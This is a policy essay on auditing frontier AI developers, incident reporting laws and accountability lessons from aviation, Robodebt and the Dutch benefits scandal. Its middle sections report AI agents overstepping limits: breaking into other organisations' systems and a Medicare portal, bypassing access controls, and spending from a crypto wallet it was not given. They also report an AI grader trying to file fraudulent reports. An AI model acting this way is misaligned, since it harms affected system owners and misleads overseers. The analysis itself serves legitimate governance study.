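METR reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Level 1 of the assurance scale normally includes direct access to the models, so this review arguably fell below it. METR had seen more in earlier reviews. In March 2026, Anthropic gave it an unredacted report and other material (METR, 2026). Brundage and colleagues count a similar review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), among the first Level 1 audits.

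The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A conclusion that depends on the models' limited abilities gets weaker with each new model.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" in the models, and were not confident that the methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would suppose.

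Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The veto right was still a weakness, because outsiders cannot know whether other companies have blocked unfavorable reviews.

The terms have since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company computers, desks, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has. Anthropic kept no veto over what they publish, according to a Japanese report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

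The first results came on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the risk that AI might speed up its own development. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a separate assessment, METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). That finding was probably unwelcome to the company, because Amodei had called for a slowdown less than two months earlier.

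Readers cannot check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, particularly for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another expert might have read it differently.

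Redaction on this scale is avoidable. Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Another independent team could check METR's judgement on the November work by reading the full evidence under a confidentiality agreement and saying publicly whether it agrees.

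Preparing records for an outside reader can also expose problems before she reads them. In July Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also reports that a single outside evaluation partner had built all the tests involved. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Outside evaluators can cause incidents too, so somebody needs to check their work as well.

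### Where the auditors come from

Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. He also thinks auditors need people to talk to more than they need a million documents. Both requirements call for staff who are scarce. If each of the six companies in the White House accord hosted a team as large as METR's at Anthropic, the teams would need 36 people in total, nearly all of whom could earn more by joining a developer. Making former employees wait two years before they could audit would exclude some of the best candidates.

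The shortage makes it hard to find auditors without ties to the people they check. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. He adds that METR's staff would probably have to withdraw if they were held to the same standard of independence as accountants, who generally cannot audit someone they have lived with or dated.

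Putting evaluators in the company's offices could strengthen these ties. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Evidence from banking partly supports her view. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision, and staff told him that examiners stationed at banks had become too deferential. Rotating evaluators after several years, as the NRC does with its inspectors, would help, but only if there are enough of them.

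Other critics worry about the auditors' beliefs because some evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long held that AI could cause a catastrophe. Some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies, according to Curi. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

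METR replied that Christiano joined only after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier labs are well suited to judge what the models can do. These points are fair and explain why the ties exist, but they don't show that the ties are harmless. Friendship with a company's staff might make an auditor too lenient, a commitment to slowing AI down might make an auditor too severe, and the two biases may not cancel out.

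Dividing the work would reduce the shortage and the conflicts. Brundage and colleagues would hold the lead auditor to the strictest rules and let recent developer employees contribute as specialists on narrow technical questions if they disclose any shareholdings. Much of an audit requires no knowledge of neural networks. An accountant with no ties to the industry can check whether the right people approved a release, whether the board committee received the monitoring team's warnings, and whether managers answered them.

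## Incident reports, records and protection for staff who speak up

An accountant can check who approved a release only if somebody kept a record of the approvals. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 soon after take-off because the four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel the previous September so that others could repair some rivets. Boeing's rules required them to record this, but nobody did. Boeing had to explain its procedures, but investigators never established who had closed the panel without its bolts, so nobody could ask that person how it had happened.

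### Following one refusal through the records

Suppose the bank refused the loan on 14 March and the applicant complains in October. The product scores each application and marks it red below 45, yellow from 45 to 59, and green at 60 or more. The bank's complaints handler looks up the following records.

| Record | What the handler finds | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Product version 4.2; the vendor replaced the model inside it on 9 March | Which system made the decision |
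| Inputs | Payslips showing a 45% fall in income; a score of 41 | Whether the bank had the right facts |
| Permissions | The loan officer could see the colour but not change it; two managers could change the cut-offs | Who had the power to prevent the refusal |
| Approvals | The executive approved version 4.2 on 6 March; the attached test included no parents returning from leave | Who accepted the risk, and what they knew |
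| Overrides | None on red cases all year; a note from the loan officer about the leave, which nobody opened | Whether human review was real |

The executive signed three days before the vendor changed the model, so she never approved the system that refused the applicant. The product's version number stayed the same, so a log that recorded only that number would not have shown the change.

The handler then runs the saved application again. The old model scores it 52, which would have sent it to an analyst. The new model scores it 41, but the score rises to 63 when the handler replaces the months of leave with the applicant's normal salary. The product therefore penalises leave, and the new model made the penalty large enough to turn a yellow score into a red one. The vendor has to explain why it changed the model without notice. The executive has to explain why she accepted a test that included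 no returning parents, and the head of lending has to explain why nobody read the loan officer's note.

If the vendor had deleted the old model, it could claim that the applicant would have got a red anyway. A general-purpose model may also give different answers to the same question, so the handler may have to run each version many times and compare how often each one refuses. If the model writes out its reasoning, the bank should keep that too, but the written reasons may not be the ones that produced the score.

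The applicant complained after seven months, but the EU AI Act requires the bank to keep its logs for only six months. In Britain a customer can generally take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman up to six years after the event. The bank makes 720,000 decisions a year, so at 50 kilobytes each, six years of records would take up 216 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Privacy is a better reason than storage for deleting the records, because they contain payslips and family circumstances that a thief could use. The bank can limit who opens them and delete them once the deadline for complaints has passed.

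The bank also has a motive to edit its own logs. One safeguard uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if the file does. Each evening the bank could calculate a hash from that day's log and the previous day's hash, and send it to the regulator. If somebody rewrote the March entries in October, hashes recalculated from the logs would no longer match the ones the regulator holds.

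This would not expose a log entry that was false from the start. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) considers a deployer that lies about which model it is running. He reviewed twenty ways of governing AI systems in use and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production, but that these are ready to use only if the deployer cooperates. An auditor could send test applications through the live product and compare the scores with those from the model named in the log.

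### How aviation separates learning from blame

Logs cannot record every near miss. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning on to other airlines.

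The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports the following year. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened, and NASA's analysts may phone with questions. They remove everything that identifies the reporter, send back the slip with the person's name on it, and add the anonymous account to a public database. If several reports describe the same hazard, NASA alerts the FAA and the industry.

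The FAA does not use these reports to punish the people who send them. It also waives the fine or suspension for a violation that it discovers in some other way, if the person meets these conditions:

- the violation was not deliberate;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unfit for the job;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
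- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days.

The immunity is limited, since the FAA can still put the violation on the person's record.

After an accident, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates. It cannot fine anyone, and its conclusions about probable cause are not admissible in lawsuits for damages, so people have less reason to treat its investigators as prosecutors. Victims can still sue and the FAA can still act, but they have to build their own cases.

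Banks could set up a shared body to collect reports from their staff, as NASA does for aviation. If forty banks use the same lending product, one analyst's suspicion about how it treats parental leave may look like noise. Similar reports from five banks would point to the vendor, but at present those analysts have nobody to send them to.

### Where forgiveness stops

Confidential reporting seems to conflict with holding named people accountable for AI decisions. An executive who could lose her career under the Senior Managers Regime has a reason not to ask for written reports of problems, and her staff have a reason not to volunteer them.

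Whether punishment helps depends on how much more careful it makes staff and how much less they report. Suppose the bank's staff make 100 mistakes a month in setting up and checking the product. A reported mistake costs £500 to fix, and an unreported one costs £5,000. Staff report 60% of their mistakes if they feel safe and 10% if they fear punishment.

- Without punishment, the mistakes cost 60 × £500 + 40 × £5,000 = £230,000 a month.
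- With punishment, the average mistake costs 0.1 × £500 + 0.9 × £5,000 = £4,550, so 80 mistakes cost £364,000.

Fear of punishment would have to halve the number of mistakes, to about 50, before punishment did more good than harm. That is unlikely for slips of attention, which people do not choose to make. It is more plausible for deliberate shortcuts, which aviation does punish.

A 2014 European aviation regulation protects people whose actions fit their training and experience, but not those guilty of gross negligence or wilful violations. The psychologist James Reason suggested asking whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same thing in that situation. If so, punishing one person will not stop others from repeating the mistake.

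| What happened at the bank | A response in line with aviation practice |
|---|---|
| An analyst misreads a chart and misses the rise in refusals | No penalty; redesign the chart |
| The whole team skips half its sample because the deadline is too short | Change the deadline, and question the manager who set it |
| An executive reads that the product failed its test, hides the result and launches it | Penalise the executive |

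Even in the first row, the analyst has to explain what happened, and the bank still has to compensate the applicants.

Pilots have a personal reason to report hazards, because they may be on the next aircraft to encounter them. An analyst at the bank loses nothing when the product refuses somebody else, so immunity may produce fewer reports at a bank than at an airline.

Companies can also abuse leniency. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had been flying 46 aircraft without compulsory checks for cracks in the fuselage. Airlines that disclose violations and correct them immediately can usually avoid a fine, but Southwest kept flying the planes for about a week, with the consent of the FAA supervisor who oversaw the airline. Inspections found cracks in six. Two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement to Congress, and Southwest later paid $7.5 million. Schemes that offer leniency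 for reporting therefore also need to protect people who report misuse of the scheme.

### Whether protection raises reporting

The clearest evidence that protecting staff increases reporting comes from Danish air traffic control. Until 2001, controllers who reported letting two aircraft get too close risked punishment and publicity, and they filed about 15 reports a year. Parliament then guaranteed confidentiality and immunity for honest mistakes. In the first year under the new law, controllers filed 980 reports.

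Many of those reports concerned minor events that nobody had written down before. Reports of aircraft getting too close, which controllers had always been supposed to file, roughly tripled, to between 40 and 50. Immunity may not explain all of the increase, because the same law made it an offence not to report. The American scheme has also grown, from a few thousand reports a year in the 1970s to around 100,000, though partly because of more flights and easier electronic forms.

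Reported incidents can rise because staff are more willing to report them, even if safety hasn't declined. A 1996 study of eight hospital wards by the management scholar Amy Edmondson found that wards with more approachable head nurses recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to discuss them. A bank that judged teams by how few incidents they reported would reward teams for not reporting them.

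### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the main American law on AI incidents, has been in force since January 2026. It requires companies to report on themselves to the state but, unlike the aviation model, offers them no immunity in return. Large frontier developers have the most extensive duties. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law's text, defines these as companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year.

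| Subject | What a large frontier developer must do |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish and follow it; review it yearly; publish and justify any material change within 30 days |
| New models | Publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments by the time of release, including the role of outside evaluators |
| Internal use | Send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months |
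| Critical safety incidents | Report them to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery; if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, tell a suitable authority within 24 hours |
| Honesty | Make no materially false or misleading statement about these risks or about following the framework |

Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalties section covers only the large ones.

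The law uses "catastrophic risk" for a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property, in one of several listed ways, such as an autonomous cyberattack. A critical safety incident is any of these:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
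- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last category covers events in which nobody has been hurt yet, so most AI near misses comparable to the United crew's would go unreported.

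Developers also decide much of what their frameworks contain. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to handling incidents "as appropriate" under an internal response plan, a promise that would be hard to enforce. Staff first investigate an incident's cause, scope and impact, then gather information for any legally required report.

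When SB 53 took effect, few companies clearly fell under it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer in late January 2026. Outsiders often cannot tell how much computing power a company used to train a model, so they cannot be sure whether it has to comply.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, assessed the first year of SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call the law a critical first step. They regard it mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy, because companies disclose what they know and the state checks their claims. But they conclude that California still has to strengthen outside evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. They also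 list basic choices the state faces in carrying out the law, including how to sort incident reports by urgency.

The assessment is a guide to making the law work, so it cannot show whether the law has made anyone safer. The people who wrote it are also close to the subject. At least three had worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed the "trust but verify" approach. One of the three, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since moved to Anthropic, and another co-author has moved to the state office that receives the incident reports. Outsiders can check little because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish its first anonymized summary of them in 2027.

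### Protecting the people who report

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, the nonprofit central to one of OpenAI's dismissals in October.

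If a case reaches court, the employee has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary protection while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's action might frighten other staff into silence. Temporary protection partly addresses the problem that colleagues judge whether it is safe to speak up long before a trial ends.

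A large developer must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. It must update the reporter monthly and share the disclosures at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except those the report accuses. The two OpenAI employees whose security warnings executives dismissed could have used this channel to reach the board, if their jobs and concerns qualified. Emailing the executives directly would not have triggered these requirements.

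OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* is broader in some respects. It lists AI safety violations and retaliation as misconduct that staff can report, and OpenAI urges staff to report concerns even if they are unsure whether they qualify. However, the category for breaches of the company's own safety policies covers only intentional violations, so it would not include a team that forgot to monitor a test. OpenAI says it welcomes other reports too.

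Employees who speak up can still suffer for it, even with legal protection. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Financial rewards seemed to encourage reporting. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but 14% in other industries. SB 53 lets a court award legal fees to an employee who wins, but offers no reward. Rewards may also attract weak claims, and when an AI safety report prevents a disaster, there is no recovered money to share.

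### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Later amendments brought the act, including its definitions, close to SB 53, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of SB 53's 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It has no special protection for whistleblowers, who have to rely on New York's general employment law.

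The EU has separate rules for the lending product and for the model inside it. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027, the vendor will have to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of linking them to its product. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination against parents could qualify even if nobody is injured. SB 53 would not cover such discrimination, regardless of how many parents the bank refused.

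The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting incidents with the most capable general-purpose models, counted from when the developer becomes aware of the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives two: five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public.

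### OpenAI's published cases

The wiki incident fell outside those categories. OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki, causing no obvious harm. OpenAI treated this as a research finding about misalignment, while its security team handled the Hugging Face intrusion as an ordinary security incident. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI then said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such behaviour.

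On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, and six reports. It also began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. By mid-October the total had reached 19 cases, which Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

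In one case that OpenAI rated critical, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used it to make a payment. OpenAI discovered this in September. The model's logged reasoning includes doubts about whether it had permission, followed by the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

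These logs let OpenAI reconstruct what the agents had done, but nobody read them in time. Another AI model, which graded the hospital-data task, did not consistently mark the behaviour as a problem. In October an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings. A company that lets one model check another therefore needs to keep the checker's records too, and review a sample of them. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all trial-and-error training and all evaluations, and blocked models from the live internet during both.

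Few of these cases would count as critical safety incidents under SB 53, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fraudulent grader comes closest, since it apparently tried to deceive its developer, but OpenAI could argue that this did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

OpenAI's voluntary scheme thus covers more than the law does, but OpenAI can narrow or abandon it. A company that discloses 19 cases also looks more dangerous than a competitor that discloses none, as the open wards did in Edmondson's study. A confidential body that collected cases from every developer would remove much of that disadvantage and could still warn them all about a shared weakness.

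### The Medicare breach

The breach of an Australian government website is a good test of these rules because its timeline is now public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get into another agency's data, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

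The breach went unnoticed for up to 54 days, and OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 more days before sending a warning. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI's governance framework also puts the investigation before the report.

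Reporting deadlines could have shortened only the second delay. If OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August, the deadlines would have applied as follows.

| Rule | Would it have covered the breach? | Deadline | Who would have heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not | 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, had it been in force | Probably not | 15 August | New York's regulator |
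| EU code of practice | Perhaps, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
| A duty to warn the owner of the affected system within 72 hours | Yes | 15 August | Services Australia, which runs the portal |

None of the three existing rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. The last row, which is hypothetical, is the only one that would clearly have helped. The warning would have come 26 days earlier, and the owner could have started repairing the weakness while OpenAI was still investigating.

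The drawback of such a duty is that early warnings are sometimes wrong, and a developer that reviews billions of runs might send hundreds of them. Aviation deals with this by accepting a short first report and adding to it later. SB 53 also allows developers to amend their reports, so they don't have to wait until they fully understand an incident.

OpenAI eventually had to explain itself. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable", Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Eight days later, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had handled the incident badly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

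The Australian side also lost time. OpenAI had emailed a public tip-off inbox that staff checked once a day, so nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. Services Australia took until 15 September to confirm the weakness, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. A call to the 24-hour hotline run by Australia's national cybersecurity agency could have started the checks the same night.

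## How ministers, officials and regulators answer

Services Australia, whose Medicare portal OpenAI's agent broke into, grew out of the Department of Human Services. In 2015 that department started Robodebt, an automated scheme that billed hundreds of thousands of people for debts they did not owe. Governments have to answer both for systems like this that they run and for those they let companies build and sell. Unlike the bank's customers, who can try another bank if refused a loan, citizens cannot take a benefit claim to another government.

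### Robodebt

In Australia, the benefit a person gets for a fortnight depends on what she earned in that fortnight. The tax records the department used showed only her earnings over a longer period, usually a year. Robodebt divided the total evenly among the fortnights in that period and treated each share as her income for that fortnight, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a student earns A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work, claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. Averaging assigns her an income of A$650 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$150 (a simplified rule), she appears to have been overpaid A$250 a fortnight and is billed A$3,250 that she does not owe. Students were at particular risk because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's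 use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains.

Before Robodebt, staff checked such mismatches by hand, often by asking employers for payslips, and handled about 20,000 cases a year. The scheme sent out about 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with five-year-old payslips. Over four and a half years it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. A public inquiry later heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

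The department designed the scheme, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, according to that inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The minister was Scott Morrison, who became prime minister three years later. Officials had plenty of warnings:

- In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not comply with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year nevertheless stated that the scheme needed no new legislation.
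- In 2017 the social policy professor Peter Whiteford warned of the error. He remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.
- From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal struck down debts that relied on averaging.
- In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that the method was unlawful. The department never asked for a final version.

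The tribunal could cancel one person's debt but could not stop the scheme. It did not publish decisions at that level, so other people could not cite them. The department avoided a binding judgment by not appealing. The ombudsman investigated in 2017, but a senior official misled the office. Its report did not call the scheme unlawful, and ministers cited it in their defence. The government gave up averaging only in November 2019, shortly before conceding a test case in the Federal Court.

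### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance, and parents must pay the rest. For years the tax administration applied an "all or nothing" rule. A parent who had received €10,000 but could prove paying only €900 of a €1,000 contribution had to repay the whole €10,000. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), which legal experts at the Council of Europe wrote at the Dutch parliament's request, reports that before the law passed in 2005, advisers at the Council of State warned against adopting it without a clause for hardship cases. Parliament added a clause, but it was too narrow to help.

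In 2013 it emerged that a criminal ring had been collecting Dutch benefits for people who lived abroad, and politicians demanded tougher action against fraud. A new anti-fraud team began treating whole groups of parents as suspects, assuming that 80% of them were "bad". Even if that figure had been right, stopping payments to the 232 families in one well-known case would have cut off about 46 innocent families. Investigators eventually found no fraud in that case.

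The tax administration also had a risk model, trained by its staff on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Each month from April 2013 to November 2019, the model gave pending applications for childcare and housing benefits a score between 0 and 1. Over 90% scored below 0.2. Staff examined as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for, without knowing the scores or what had caused them. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score, which the data protection authority later ruled was discriminatory. In a letter to parliament, the finance ministry acknowledged that people with low incomes, single parents and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among the highest-scoring childcare applicants (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021).

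Most victims of the scandal had probably never come into contact with this model. The benefits agency's study *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reports that the model selected almost 93,000 applications from just over 80,000 people, only about 5,500 of whom were also recognised victims. Staff were harsh, but no harsher with the selected cases than with others. In a sample of childcare cases selected by the model, 221 parents did not reply fully to a request for documents, and staff sent a reminder to only 71 of them, compared with 14 out of 197 in cases that staff had found by another method.

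The agency conducted the study itself, although two outside professors checked its design and results. The study did not test whether the model had picked the right people. But its findings fit the rest of the record, in which the law and the way officials applied it caused most of the harm. Between 2012 and 2019, officials labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent, and the label was unjustified in 94% of cases.

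Warnings were missed here too. In 2017 the ombudsman criticised the treatment of the 232 families, and the tax administration's chief legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, described serious problems in an internal memo. Parliament did not see the full memo until December 2020. The courts did not help most parents, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

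### Who paid and who did not

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | None resigned over it while it ran. The royal commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he rejects. | A junior finance minister resigned in 2019 and the whole government in January 2021. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first in the election two months later, and he stayed in office. |
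| Officials | An anti-corruption inquiry made findings against two. A separate inquiry found that 12 had broken the public service code, 97 times in all. | Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax administration. |
| Taxpayers | A settlement of A$1.8 billion in 2021, mostly refunds and cancelled debts, and a further A$475 million agreed in 2025 | €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, with €11.3 billion budgeted in all |

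The royal commission criticised Morrison for not asking the obvious question of why officials had first told him that the scheme would need new legislation and later that it would not. On Thompson's view of negligent ignorance, this would count against him. A finding of corruption requires more than negligence, and Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, NACC (2026), cleared him and three officials in March 2026. It found that two other officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by misleading colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015 and Serena Wilson by misleading the ombudsman in 2017.

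Neither faces prosecution. According to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, there was too little admissible evidence, because a criminal court could not hear important admissions people had made to investigators. In aviation, a similar limit on prosecution is deliberate, since accident investigators learn more when their findings stay out of court. Such a limit is harder to accept when the person giving the account misled an ombudsman. One victim, who had lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, called the outcome "grossly disappointing", Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports.

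The NACC, the forum in this case, also had to be held to account. The royal commission referred the six people to it in July 2023. Eleven months later, the NACC declined to investigate, essentially because it thought it could add nothing of value (Robertson, 2025, *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*). The NACC's inspector then found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. The investigation began in April 2025, almost ten years after the scheme. Without an inspector to question the NACC, there would probably have been no findings against anyone.

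The Dutch state has struggled to compensate victims on time, even under court order. By the end of 2025 it had recognised 43,753 victims, who each receive at least €30,000. Courts had ordered the compensation agency to decide by a set date 17,937 times, and it had missed the date in 14,083 of those cases, according to official answers to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The agency pays penalties for lateness out of public money, and in June 2026 the highest administrative court concluded that these payments no longer worked as an incentive.

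The same month, the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the people compensated had not been victims. If so, they received at least €600 million between them. Officials had repeatedly warned of this, but politicians feared being accused of treating parents unfairly again, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Sandra Palmen, the junior minister in charge, who wrote the 2017 memo, called the report incorrect and incomplete in a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that the records in question show only that the tax administration sent a standard letter, not how a parent responded, and she refused to reopen the cases.

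### Which lessons apply to AI

Both systems were much simpler than today's AI. Anyone can check Robodebt's averaging with a calculator. The Dutch model learned from examples, but it only ranked applications by a list of indicators, and people made the decisions. Neither system could write a reason for a decision or act without instructions, so the cases are poor evidence about dangers specific to agents or general-purpose models.

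These cases are good evidence that a government can persist with a harmful system even when experts understand exactly what is wrong with it. A more explainable AI system would not have helped a department that already had its own lawyers' advice. The Dutch case also weakens the idea that having a person make the final decision is enough, because a person decided every case the model selected. Staff who did not know why they had received a file could not tell whether the model was picking the wrong people, and the rule they were applying was ruinous in any case.

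More complex systems would make some errors harder to detect and dispute. Whiteford could recognise Robodebt's mistake from the outside because it was a single wrong formula. If a language model had estimated the debts, some letters would have been right and others wrong for no obvious reason, and critics would have needed thousands of cases to find a pattern. The burden of proof therefore matters even more, because a person can dispute a formula's result with a few payslips but has little way to dispute a model's score unless the government has to justify it.

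### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government has had a Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019. It applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone gets a visa or a benefit. Before launch, the senior official in charge of the programme must complete a questionnaire about the system, its data and the people it affects, and publish the result. The questionnaire score puts the system on one of four levels.

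| Level | Likely effect on people | Who makes the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
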